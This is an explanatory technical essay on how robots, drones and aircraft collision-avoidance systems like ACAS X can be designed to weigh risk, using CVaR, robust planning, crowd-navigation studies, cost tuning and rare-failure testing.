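If one policy covers many risk levels, an operator can change its caution without retraining it. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) did this for mobile robots by learning a range of policies together. In its experiments, the method was safer and performed better than the alternatives, including other distributional learners. NAVER LABS's *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021) describes the policies as ranging from cautious to risk-neutral.

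Someone still has to choose the risk setting, and the best one can vary from place to place. *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2023) applies distributional learning to a tiny drone whose risk tolerance adapts as it flies among obstacles. Zeng and Dixit trained separate walking policies and had the robot determine which one suited the ground.

Training used 2,048 simulated robots on flat ground and took about 15 minutes. Zeng and Dixit tested a risk-neutral policy and policies with five values of β in eight simulated conditions absent from training. The 5% policy did best in four of them, including rough ground and random pushes. With delayed commands or drifting sensors, its average reward was nearly twice that of the risk-neutral policy. On a slope, however, the risk-neutral policy did best.

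Three of the policies also ran on a real robot. In the grass test, the robot walked on turf with soft cones hidden underneath, and a trial succeeded if the robot stayed upright for 80 seconds.

| Policy | Time on flat ground | Time on ramp | Success on ramp | Success on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5% | 18.0 s | 19.0 s | 55% | 85% |
| β = 25% | 15.0 s | 12.5 s | 70% | 60% |
| Risk-neutral | 12.0 s | 7.4 s | 30% | 55% |

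All three policies always succeeded on flat ground, so there the caution only cost time. On the ramp, the most cautious policy took such short steps that it sometimes failed to climb, while the risk-neutral one tended to lose its balance. (The paper reports 15 trials per entry, but 15 trials cannot give rates such as 55% or 70%, so one of the figures must be wrong. In any case, with so few trials the smaller differences could easily be chance.)

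The robot chose between policies during operation using a *bandit* algorithm, which tries each option for short periods and gradually favours the one that earns the most reward. Within about two minutes it settled on the risk-neutral policy on flat ground and the 25% policy on the ramp. On grass it ruled out the 5% policy and split its choices between the other two.

But the 5% policy stayed upright most often on grass. The bandit rejected it because it earned the least reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their selector does not favour safer policies with lower rewards. Choosing the level of caution by average reward brings back the risk-neutral objective that the cautious policies were meant to replace. Scoring the policies on CVaR or falls could avoid this, although the selector would need much longer than two minutes to learn about rare falls.

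A robot can also adjust its caution from moment to moment. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots in crowds with a learned policy and a safety filter. At each step, the policy proposes a speed and a turn, divides a risk budget among the nearby obstacles, and sets how much extra distance to keep from each.

The filter then finds the closest command that meets a safety condition for the three nearest obstacles. The condition limits how fast the robot's clearance can shrink, with a stricter limit when less clearance is left. Since obstacles may swerve, the filter applies CVaR to the condition. The policy trains with the filter in place, so it learns which risk levels and distances lead to good trips.

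In simulations with 20 moving obstacles, a robot using DiffCVaR reached its goal without a collision in 97.0% of 500 trips. The success rate was 54.6% for a filter with a fixed risk level and no learned policy, and 52.0% for a filter that adjusted its risk level by hand-written rules. With 30 obstacles, more than in training, DiffCVaR succeeded in 88.2% of trips and the fixed filter in 40.4%.

Most of that advantage does not come from adjusting the risk level, as Wang and colleagues' own tests of reduced versions show.

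| Version | Success | Average time of successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| Learned risk levels and distances | 97.0% | 14.4 s |
| Fixed risk levels, learned distances | 92.0% | 13.0 s |
| Learned risk levels, fixed distances | 85.4% | 13.0 s |
| Both fixed | 84.8% | 12.8 s |
| No filter | 80.4% | 6.4 s |

With both the risk levels and the distances fixed, the robot succeeds in 84.8% of trips, about 30 percentage points more than with the fixed filter alone. The learned policy and the joint training account for that gain. Learning the risk levels adds 5 points if the robot also learns its distances, but almost nothing otherwise.

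It is unclear how much time the full system adds. In this table it takes more than twice as long as the version without a filter. In the main comparison, the same system with the same success rate averages 6.9 seconds, slightly more than the fixed filter's 6.6. With 30 obstacles, the full system averages 16.3 seconds against the fixed filter's 6.8, and 4% of the full system's trips run out of time. These averages leave out failed trips, so a method that succeeds only when the way is fairly clear looks faster than it is.

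DiffCVaR also has a mathematical guarantee, but it is too weak to be useful at the settings in the experiments. It guarantees that a trip is safe with probability at least (1 − b)ᴷ, where b is the risk budget per step and K is the number of steps. With a budget of 0.5 and ten steps a second, the guaranteed probability for a 7-second trip is 0.5⁷⁰, which is practically zero. Guaranteeing 95% for the same trip would require a budget of about 0.0007, and the filter would then often find no command that meets the condition. Even with a budget of 0.5, the filter relaxes the condition when no command meets it. The evidence for DiffCVaR's safety is therefore its 97% success rate in a simulator, where the filter was given the exact probabilities of each obstacle's swerves.

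## Allow for errors in the system's own risk estimates

Outside a simulator, a robot has to estimate how likely an obstacle is to swerve, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty can come from *chance*, which remains however much the robot learns, or from *ignorance*, which more information would reduce. Whether a load falls as the robot passes is a matter of chance, while uncertainty about a Mars rover's position is ignorance. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues, 2019) addresses planning under both, where actions have random outcomes and sensors show only part of the state.

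Uncertainty about the risk doesn't change the average loss from a single trip, but it can make heavy losses over many trips more likely. Suppose the fast route across the building site has a 1% chance of losing the robot on each crossing. Over 100 crossings, the chance of losing four or more robots is about 2%. Now suppose the risk per crossing is either 0.1% or 1.9%, and nobody knows which. If the two figures are equally likely, the overall chance of losing the robot on one crossing is still 1%, but the chance of losing four or more over 100 crossings is about 6%. The chance is higher because a wrong estimate affects every trip, so the error doesn't average out over many trips the way bad luck tends to.

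An error in a risk estimate can matter more than the choice of risk measure. The table uses a failure penalty of 1,000 minutes and compares the original estimates with three cases in which one estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

| True chance of loss (fast, slow) | Average cost (fast, slow) | CVaR at 5% (fast, slow) | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.1% (as estimated) | 20, 31 | 210, 50 | Depends on the measure |
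| 10%, 0.1% | 110, 31 | 1,010, 50 | Slow |
| 0.1%, 0.1% | 11, 31 | 30, 50 | Fast |
| 1%, 1% | 20, 40 | 210, 230 | Fast |

With the original estimates, a risk-neutral robot goes fast and a robot that uses CVaR goes slow. In the other three rows, the two measures agree, and one of the two robots has taken the wrong route. (If the slow route's true risk is 0.01%, the two measures still disagree.)

Ruling out errors of this size takes a lot of data. If the slow route really loses 1% of robots, 100 crossings would still pass without a loss 37% of the time, and 300 crossings would do so about 5% of the time. Ruling out a loss rate above 0.1% with the same confidence as 300 loss-free crossings give for 1% would take about 3,000.

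### Plan against a set of probabilities

*Distributionally robust* planning replaces the single estimate with a set of plausible probability distributions. The planner calculates each plan's average loss under every distribution in the set and picks the plan whose highest average loss is lowest.

Suppose long experience has established that the fast route's risk is 1%, but the slow route's risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. The worst average is 20 for the fast route and 40 for the slow route, so the robot takes the fast one. If the fast route's risk could also be ten times the estimate, its worst average rises to 110 and the robot takes the slow route.

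A planner that minimizes CVaR is of this kind. Let outcome i have estimated probability pᵢ and cost gᵢ. An imaginary opponent may replace the estimates with any probabilities qᵢ that add up to 1, as long as no qᵢ exceeds pᵢ/β. To make the average cost as high as possible, the opponent raises the probability of the worst outcome to its limit, then the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. (The last outcome may need only part of its allowance.) All the probability is then on the worst fraction β of cases, because multiplying their total estimated probability, β, by 1/β gives 1. The average cost is now the average over those cases, which is the CVaR.

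The threshold formula for CVaR confirms that the opponent can't do better. For any threshold s,

Σqᵢgᵢ = s + Σqᵢ(gᵢ − s) ≤ s + Σqᵢ max(gᵢ − s, 0) ≤ s + (1/β) Σpᵢ max(gᵢ − s, 0).

CVaR is the smallest value that the last expression can take, so no permitted average exceeds it.

At β = 5%, the opponent can multiply any probability by up to 20. The fast route's chance of loss rises from 1% to 20%, and its average cost becomes 0.2 × 1,010 + 0.8 × 10 = 210. The slow route's chance of loss rises from 0.1% to 2%, and its average cost becomes 50. These averages match the earlier CVaRs.

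*Risk-Aware Planning and Control in Extreme Environments* (Dixit, 2023) gives the general theorem that every coherent risk measure is a worst-case average over some set of distributions. CVaR is coherent, so a designer can justify it as protection against wrong estimates as well as bad luck.

However, CVaR applies the same factor to every route, regardless of how well the route's risk is known. In the last row of the table, the slow route's estimate is wrong and the fast route's is right, but CVaR with the original estimates still picks the slow route. CVaR also can't protect against an outcome that the estimate leaves out, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero.

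The shape of the set matters too. Dixit studies sets based on *total variation distance*, which limits the total probability the opponent can move. If the opponent can move one percentage point, the chances of loss become 2% and 1.1%, the averages become 30 and 41, and the robot goes fast. Moving the same amount on both routes raises both averages equally, so the ranking always matches the risk-neutral one. This kind of set is more useful with a limit on the probability of failure, where Dixit shows that it has the same effect as tightening the limit. If the limit is 1% and estimates could be 0.4 percentage points too low, the planner should keep its estimate at or below 0.6%.

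### The freezing robot problem

Allowing for every error can leave a robot with no acceptable action. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a well-known case of this, the *freezing robot problem*, in 2010. Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) explains it in full.

A simple planner predicts each person's path separately, usually by assuming that they keep walking at the same velocity. The prediction becomes less certain the further ahead it extends. If a person's velocity could be off by 0.5 m/s in any direction, then in four seconds they could be anywhere in a circle of more than 12 m². Two or three such circles could cover the 20 m² of cafeteria floor that Trautman's robot used. The planner then finds no clear path, so the robot stops or makes a large and sometimes dangerous detour.

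Better prediction helps keep a robot from freezing in a sparse crowd, but Trautman argues that the robot would still freeze in a dense one even if it could predict every path perfectly. When people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. Adding people to a fixed area reduces the free space between their paths, and uncertainty about those paths reduces it further.

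People get through crowds like this because they make room for each other. The missing piece is therefore that the people's paths depend on the robot's. Trautman's planner, *interacting Gaussian processes*, starts with a separate distribution over paths for each person and for the robot. It multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by

1 − α × exp(−d²/(2h²))

for every pair and every moment, where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety distance and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at three times h. Combinations in which everyone shifts a little keep most of their probability, while those with a near miss lose it. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, observes what people do, and calculates again.

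Trautman warns against a simpler version that assumes everyone will get out of the way, because it would produce an aggressive and potentially dangerous robot. The joint model assumes that the robot will do some of the avoiding itself. If someone keeps approaching, the observations gradually outweigh the assumption that the person will yield, and the robot goes around them.

### Evidence from a cafeteria

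In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues report 488 runs in which a robot had to travel 6 m in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was managing to avoid the other, and the operator had to stop the robot.

The planner with separate predictions also faced denser crowds than the other two. The last column corrects for this by reweighting the published counts to match that planner's mix of crowd densities.

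| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe at equal densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint avoidance | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint avoidance and likely destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The benefit shrinks from a factor of about three to a factor of two, which is still large. The correction is rough because the best planner had only five runs in the two densest groups. The robot with separate predictions often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, and it couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely.

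A fourth planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed it predicted to be safe. It had no unsafe runs, but it stopped making progress above 0.55 people per square metre. Whether it is worse than the joint planner depends on how bad a delay is compared with an emergency stop. It couldn't steer, so a cautious planner that could steer might do better.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, and Trautman and colleagues think this probably influenced the crowd. People may make more room for a robot when its operator is nearby.

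### How far to rely on people making room

Later studies suggest that people often do less than their share to avoid collisions with robots. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) found that people did significantly less of the avoiding than the robot at both sites it studied, and at one site they were on average not even minimally cooperative.

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners in simulations based on recordings of real pedestrians. No planner had a collision when the simulated people reacted to the robot, but between 9% and 71% of runs ended in one when they only repeated their recorded movements. Real people fall somewhere in between, so a test in which everyone reacts can make a planner look much safer than it is.

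One approach is to estimate how cooperative each person is. *PRISM* (2026) infers from people's movements how readily they yield. In simulation, this reduced the share of runs with collisions from 19% to 12%. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) plans using probabilities for the different ways people might respond, arguing that expecting one definite response is too assertive.

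Robots can also learn to move through denser crowds. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a simulated robot among 11 to 16 people in a 3 m square and tested it with 21. The robot rarely froze, and it reached its goal without a collision in 86% of runs. ORCA, a standard planner that assumes both parties share responsibility for avoiding collisions, did so in 75%, even though it received everyone's true position and velocity.

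Zhang and colleagues' objective penalises getting close to people, but reduces the penalty as the crowd gets denser. Without that reduction, the success rate fell to 80%, about the same as with no penalty. The reduction is a sensible way to prevent freezing, but it also lets the robot get closer to people where there are the most people to hit. One run in seven still failed or included a collision, which would be far too many in a real corridor.

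### When the objective itself may be wrong

A robot that predicts perfectly can still do harm if its objective omits something. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted, rather than as definitive.

Suppose the designer of the building site robot tested it only on dry ground, and the objective includes no penalty for driving through wet concrete. The robot would have behaved the same way in those tests whether the penalty was 0, 100 or 1,000. The tests therefore give no evidence of which penalty the designer would want, and the robot shouldn't assume that it is zero.

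The method has three steps:

1. Work out how the robot would behave in the test environment under the written objective.
2. Consider many candidates for the intended objective. A candidate becomes more probable if it gives that behaviour a high score compared with the alternatives.
3. Draw a sample of candidates and choose the path that does best under the least favourable of them.

This method again plans against a set, this time of objectives instead of probabilities. The third step is needed because averaging the candidate objectives would produce another fixed objective. In the example, the penalty under the worst candidate is 1,000, so the robot takes a detour.

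The worst case depends on what the robot compares each option with. If every candidate gives standing still a score of zero, moving must beat zero under all of them, so a very uncertain robot stays where it is. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing paths with typical behaviour in the test environment. Results also improved when they took the worst candidate separately at each step, which is more cautious than using one candidate for the whole path.

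The main experiment in "Inverse Reward Design" used a grid with dirt, grass and a target. The designer wrote the objective for a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the robot was tested on a new map that was 5% lava, which the objective did not account for. A robot that followed the objective literally often drove through the lava, and one that used inverse reward design did so less often. In another version, lava looked like grass on one sensor and like the target on the other, and the robot using inverse reward design headed for a target that looked like a target on both.

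The method worked reliably when the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain. It did worse when the written objective scored labels from a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighting of its raw sensor readings that explained behaviour based on those labels, and estimate the uncertainty in that weighting.

The experiment favoured the method because the only new terrain was deadly. A robot that refused to enter anything unfamiliar would have done just as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a pot of gold, and they expect asking the designer to be the key to a better solution. The experiment involved no human designers, and the method assumes that the intended objective is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure and that designers make random mistakes rather than systematic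 ones.

### When uncertainty calls for action

Extra caution is a poor response to uncertainty if the robot could easily find out more, or if waiting makes its position worse. Otherwise, it seems natural for a less certain robot to be more careful. Some calculations accidentally have the opposite effect. For example, worse tracking data can lower a satellite's computed probability of collision, making a maneuver seem less necessary.

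Suppose the fast route's chance of loss is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability, and the failure penalty is 5,000. Travel minutes plus expected penalty average 60 for the fast route and 35 for the slow one, so a robot that can't learn more takes the slow route. Now suppose it can safely inspect the fast route in five minutes and find out which figure is right. It then takes the fast route if the risk is 0.1%, for a total of 15, and the slow route otherwise, for a total of 35. Adding the five minutes of inspection brings the average total to 30. Compared with always taking the slow route, inspecting first shortens the average trip by five minutes and leaves the chance of loss at 0.1%.

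A planner that considers only the worst case would not inspect. In that case, the inspection finds the higher risk and the robot takes the slow route anyway, for a total of 40 minutes, including five for the inspection. Such a planner could avoid the fast route forever without learning that it is safe.

To value an inspection properly, a planner must represent what the robot might learn and how its plan would then change. Ahmadi and colleagues do this with a *belief*, a set of probabilities, one for each possible state, which the robot updates after every observation. No algorithm can find the best risk-averse policy for every problem of this kind, so they use controllers with limited memory.

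A robot can also inspect ground by moving closer to it. As Dixit notes, STEP's risk score for poorly seen ground falls once the robot is near enough to see it well, so a robot that always kept its distance could keep making unnecessary detours.

Acting early can also keep a robot from getting stuck. Zhu and colleagues' planner looks for a group of people heading roughly the right way and joins it. In one simulated scene, the direct path was clear at first but led into an oncoming crowd still beyond the robot's 5 m sensing range. Robots that headed straight for the goal got stuck in the crowd, while the one that had joined a group took a detour and arrived first.

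Across all the tests with recorded movements, the robot took an average of 22 seconds when it joined groups, compared with 41 seconds when the same controller headed straight for the goal. No runs timed out when it joined groups, compared with 15% when it went straight. But collisions were slightly more common, at 12% compared with 9%. In denser artificial crowds, joining groups reduced collisions from 9% to 1%, so joining a group early seems to make the robot safer mainly when people move in clear streams.

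## Set the level of caution and test it

Every method so far requires the owner to set a number, such as a failure penalty, a limit on the probability of failure or a value of β for CVaR. The owner can base it on money values, regulators' limits, people's stated choices or their behaviour. These sources can give very different numbers, partly because they include different people.

### Where the number can come from

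Ordinary prices are usually enough to set the failure penalty for damage to property. If a lost robot costs £60,000 to replace and each minute of delay costs £2 in idle labour, the penalty is 30,000 minutes. The two routes across the building site are equally good at a penalty of 2,222 minutes, so the robot should take the slower one.

Deaths have no market price, so governments often value preventing them by what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. Suppose people would pay £20 on average to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. A group of 100,000 would then pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. If each minute saved is worth £2, saving 20 minutes would justify up to a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing someone. Many site managers would refuse that trade, so it is worth working out what risks a money value permits before adopting it. The value placed on preventing a death also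 depends on income, because richer people can pay more for the same reduction in risk.

A regulator may instead set a maximum risk per person per year, which the designer has to convert into a limit for each action. If a worker's risk must stay below 1 in 100,000 a year and the robot passes that worker 5,000 times a year, each pass may carry a risk of at most 1 in 500 million. The regulator could also require a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. That is easier to check, but it allows as much risk as the old system posed. Both kinds of limit can protect people who have no say in how the owner runs the machine.

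Designers can also ask people to choose between gambles, as in the tests of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The answers represent only those who took part, often engineers or operators. People also tend to give small probabilities extra weight. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, use a leading model of this behaviour, cumulative prospect theory. In one version, a probability p gets the weight

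pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c),

where c is between 0 and 1. At c = 0.7, a 1% chance counts as 3.8% and a 0.1% chance as 0.79%. If costs count at face value, the break-even penalty on the building site drops from 2,222 minutes to about 660. The designer has to decide whether that extra weight is a preference to respect or an error to correct.

Markowitz and colleagues built probability weighting into a simulated robot that crosses a crowd. The robot had fewer bad outcomes than one trained on the average reward, but was slightly slower. Its objective only rewarded progress and penalized time, with no penalty for collisions. Crashing halfway therefore scored higher than standing still, and no weighting of probabilities can fix that.

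### Infer risk attitudes from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an objective that would explain a person's actions. It usually assumes the person is risk-neutral, so it attributes all their caution to high penalties.

Suppose instead that a person judges routes by CVaR, with a known failure penalty of 1,000 minutes. If they take the slow route, their β must be between about 0.1% and 45%. If they also prefer the slow route to having a worker carry the part, which always counts as 100 minutes, their β must be above 1.4%. Each further choice can narrow the range. But a risk-neutral person with a failure penalty of 5,000 minutes would make the same two choices, so the method requires either known penalties or a wide variety of choices.

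In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), Majumdar, Singh and colleagues infer both the costs and the risk measure, allowing for attitudes from risk-neutral to worst-case. They tested their method on ten people playing a driving game in a simulator. According to a longer version of the study, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), one minute of data per person was enough to infer and mimic driving styles from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. The method predicted the drivers' behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when their cars were in significant danger.

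This is good evidence that drivers differ and that a risk-neutral model misses some of the difference, but much weaker evidence about how much risk a real car should take. Nobody could get hurt in the game, and a minute of driving shows little about how someone would weigh a one-in-a-million crash.

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents another method and demonstrates it on simulated decision-makers in a grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers. It also points out that the most informative choices may be so risky that people refuse to take part.

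Inferred risk attitudes also leave out bystanders. A driver who speeds up to save five minutes gets all the time saved, while pedestrians share the danger. A car that copies the driver's risk attitude would also endanger pedestrians for the driver's benefit. Asking passengers how cautious they want the car to be has the same problem. One remedy is to let the owner or passenger choose the trade-off for risks to themselves and their property, and to set a separate limit on the risk to everyone else.

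### ACAS X, an objective with published costs

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend if it predicts a conflict. It makes this prediction by extending both flight paths in straight lines and applying many hand-written rules. In US monitoring data, more than 80% of its alerts came during normal operations. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with an objective.

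*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) lists the costs for an early version of the collision avoidance system. A near-collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near-collision | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an alert | 0.009 |
| Reversing an alert | 0.01 |
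| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

The values were chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". Ignoring the smaller terms, an alert is worthwhile under this objective if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. If one near-collision in ten were an actual collision, up to 1,000 alerts would be worthwhile to prevent one collision.

The basic version describes a situation by five quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they pass, and the current advice to the pilot. Dividing these into steps gives 8.7 million possible states. A computer starts at the moment the aircraft pass, gives a penalty of 1 to every state with less than 100 feet of separation, and works backwards one second at a time. For each state and action, it adds the immediate penalty to the average penalty of the states that could come next. The calculation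 took less than a minute and produced a 263-megabyte table.

In flight, the system looks up its current state every second and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. If its sensor readings fit several states, it averages each action's cost across those states, weighted by their probability.

In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for telling the pilot to descend, 0.013 for giving no alert and 0.020 for telling the pilot to climb. The cost of giving no alert included alerts that might be necessary later. The system chose the descent, although the alert itself accounted for 0.01 of the cost, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS told the pilot to climb and reversed the advice ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart.

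The table also contained some surprises. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the system sometimes delays its alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher, to avoid having to reverse its advice. More worryingly, the early version never issued a first alert in the last five seconds. Its model assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, so a late alert carried a penalty and no benefit. Changing the penalties would have been the wrong fix, because the error was in the model of the pilot. Later versions allow for faster responses.

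### How the designers tuned the costs

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round, the team computed a new table and tested it on millions of encounters generated by a model based on nine months of US radar data. They also replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from busy airspace. They compared the results with TCAS, listed the worst shortcomings and changed the penalties that seemed to cause them. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

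The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite, which strictly limited the system to one.

Early versions also issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive ones that require pilots to climb or descend. The team raised the general penalty for issuing an alert and added another that grew with the change in vertical speed the alert required. The system then replaced many of the disruptive alerts with milder ones, such as advice to level off.

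| Measure | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Near-collision risk | 59% lower |
| Alerts | 59% fewer |
| Disruptive alerts | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% fewer |
| Strengthened alerts | 6% more |

One passage in the paper gives the reduction in alerts as 50%. Strengthened alerts increased because the system starts with milder advice and strengthens it only if necessary.

For every 10,000 near-collisions that would happen without any system, about 360 happen with TCAS and 148 with ACAS X. ACAS X itself causes more than half of those 148. Holland and colleagues rightly examine these near-collisions separately, because they endanger people who would otherwise have been safe.

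The reduction in alerts may be overstated. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the recorded encounters were ones in which TCAS had issued an alert. Replaying them can therefore show which TCAS alerts ACAS X avoids, but not where ACAS X would issue an alert and TCAS wouldn't. In 2014 a specialist working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told an industry forum that a later version issued 30% to 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. The Flight Safety Foundation (2014), which reported the talk, also put the probability of a near-collision with ACAS X at roughly 40% to 60% of the probability with TCAS.

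In February 2025, the European Commission (2025) adopted a regulation that allows the use of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant for large aircraft, in European airspace. According to FlightGlobal, aircraft authorised to carry more than 19 passengers, or with a maximum take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes, must have either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS. EASA, the European regulator, describes ACAS Xa as the only variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS in European airspace.

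In the United States, the question became urgent after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB (2026), which investigates US air accidents, asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing airliners. *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (de Vries, 2026) reports that Congress had left for its summer recess by late July 2026 without agreeing on a final aviation safety bill.

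The NTSB also asked the FAA to study lowering the altitudes below which ACAS Xa suppresses its alerts. Near the ground, the suppression rule has the same effect as an infinite penalty on alerts, whatever the table contains. Anyone who checks an objective should therefore also look for rules that override it.

### Draw the trade-off curve

The same approach works for a robot or a car:

1. Choose one weight, such as the failure penalty, and try values over a wide range, for example 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000.
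2. Compute or train a policy for each value, run them all on the same test cases, and record the average time and the failure rate.
3. Plot time against failures. Discard every *dominated* setting, meaning one that another setting beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.
4. Choose among the rest by how much extra time each avoided failure costs.
5. Repeat the indifference-point test on the chosen objective, because tuning may have changed the risk it accepts.

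For an alerting system, the curve shows the number of alerts instead of time. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos drew one by varying the alert cost from 0 to 1. They also compared several versions of the system on encounters based on radar data. The robust versions in the table plan for the worst of three assumptions about how erratically aircraft move.

| System | Alert cost | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
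|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | None | 113 | 92.9% |
| Standard | 0.01 | 8.75 | 93.2% |
| Robust | 0.01 | 2.95 | 96.3% |
| Robust | 0.10 | 29 | 83.1% |

(The alert rates are high because the simulated encounters are mostly close ones.)

The robust version with an alert cost of 0.10 has fewer near-collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS. None of the three new versions beats another on both measures. Lowering the robust version's alert cost from 0.10 to 0.01 adds 1,320 alerts per 10,000 encounters and prevents about 26 near-collisions, or about 51 extra alerts for each near-collision prevented. At an alert cost of 0.10, one near-collision counts as much as 10 alerts, and at 0.01 it counts as much as 100. Preventing a near-collision is therefore not worth 51 extra alerts at 0.10 but is at 0.01, and the two versions behave accordingly. Someone who would accept 51 extra alerts to prevent a near-collision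 should choose 0.01.

If a planner finds the true optimum for its objective, no other policy can have fewer alerts without more near-collisions, because that policy would score better on the objective. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) includes a proof. This property depends on the model being right, and learned policies are rarely optimal, so dominated settings do occur in practice. In Zeng and Dixit's ramp tests, for instance, the walking policy with the middle level of caution dominated the most cautious one.

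Trying a range of penalty values can also miss useful settings, as in the Mars landing example. Varying a limit on the probability of failure instead can find some of them.

### How many clean runs are enough

A system that never fails in testing can still be dangerous. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n.

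Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000, and if two fail, it rises to about 63,000. Showing that the limit of 1 in 500 million for passing a worker is met would take 1.5 billion clean passes, or more than 47 years at one pass per second.

The runs also have to be independent and representative. Thirty thousand crossings on dry afternoons provide little evidence about crossings in the rain. If the team changes the software, they have to restart the count unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the risk.

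When a team picks the best of many settings, that setting may have done well by chance. If the team gives 300 runs to each of 20 settings that all have a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about 63%. The team should therefore test the chosen setting again on new cases. Repeatedly tuning costs on the same recorded encounters, as with ACAS X, similarly risks overfitting the costs to those encounters.

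Comparing two settings can take even more runs than testing one. Reliably distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes nearly 5,000 separate runs of each setting. Running both settings on the same cases, as Holland and colleagues did, usually reduces that number because differences between cases no longer add noise to the comparison.

### Search for rare failures

Simulation makes larger tests practical, but it can still waste nearly all its runs on uneventful trips. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a falling load hits the robot on 1 in 10,000 trips. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around a million ordinary simulations. If the simulator instead makes a load hit the robot on one trip in ten and counts each hit as a thousandth of a hit, about 900 runs give the same accuracy. The method only helps with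 dangers the designer knew to make more common.

*Splitting* approaches a rare failure in stages. The tester runs 1,000 simulations, keeps the 100 that came closest to a failure and starts the next 1,000 from copies of them. If one run in ten gets through each stage, four stages can reach failures with a probability of 1 in 10,000. An ordinary test of 4,000 runs would probably contain no such failures.

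A search algorithm can also choose the disturbances, such as a forklift turning or a sensor dropping out. It earns a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the sequence of events is fairly likely. This is a good way to find faults to fix, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the algorithm picks disturbances far more often than they would happen naturally.

For a system small enough to store in a table, a computer can calculate the failure probability from every state. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos did this for all 8.7 million states in eight seconds. Simulating each state separately would have taken 17 years, even at one minute per state. The results show where the system is most likely to fail, but the probabilities are only as accurate as the model of how aircraft move. They therefore also tested the system with aircraft that moved more or less erratically than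 in the model. The system performed worse as the mismatch grew, but it still outperformed TCAS.

### Count needless stops and alerts

A test that records only failures will favour a system that stops all the time, so it also has to measure the downsides of caution. In simulation, the tester can replay each case without the stop or alert, and if nothing bad happens, the intervention was needless.

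The system should give some needless alerts. With an alert penalty of 0.01, an alert is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a near-collision. About 99 of every 100 alerts close to that threshold will be needless, even if the system's estimates are perfect.

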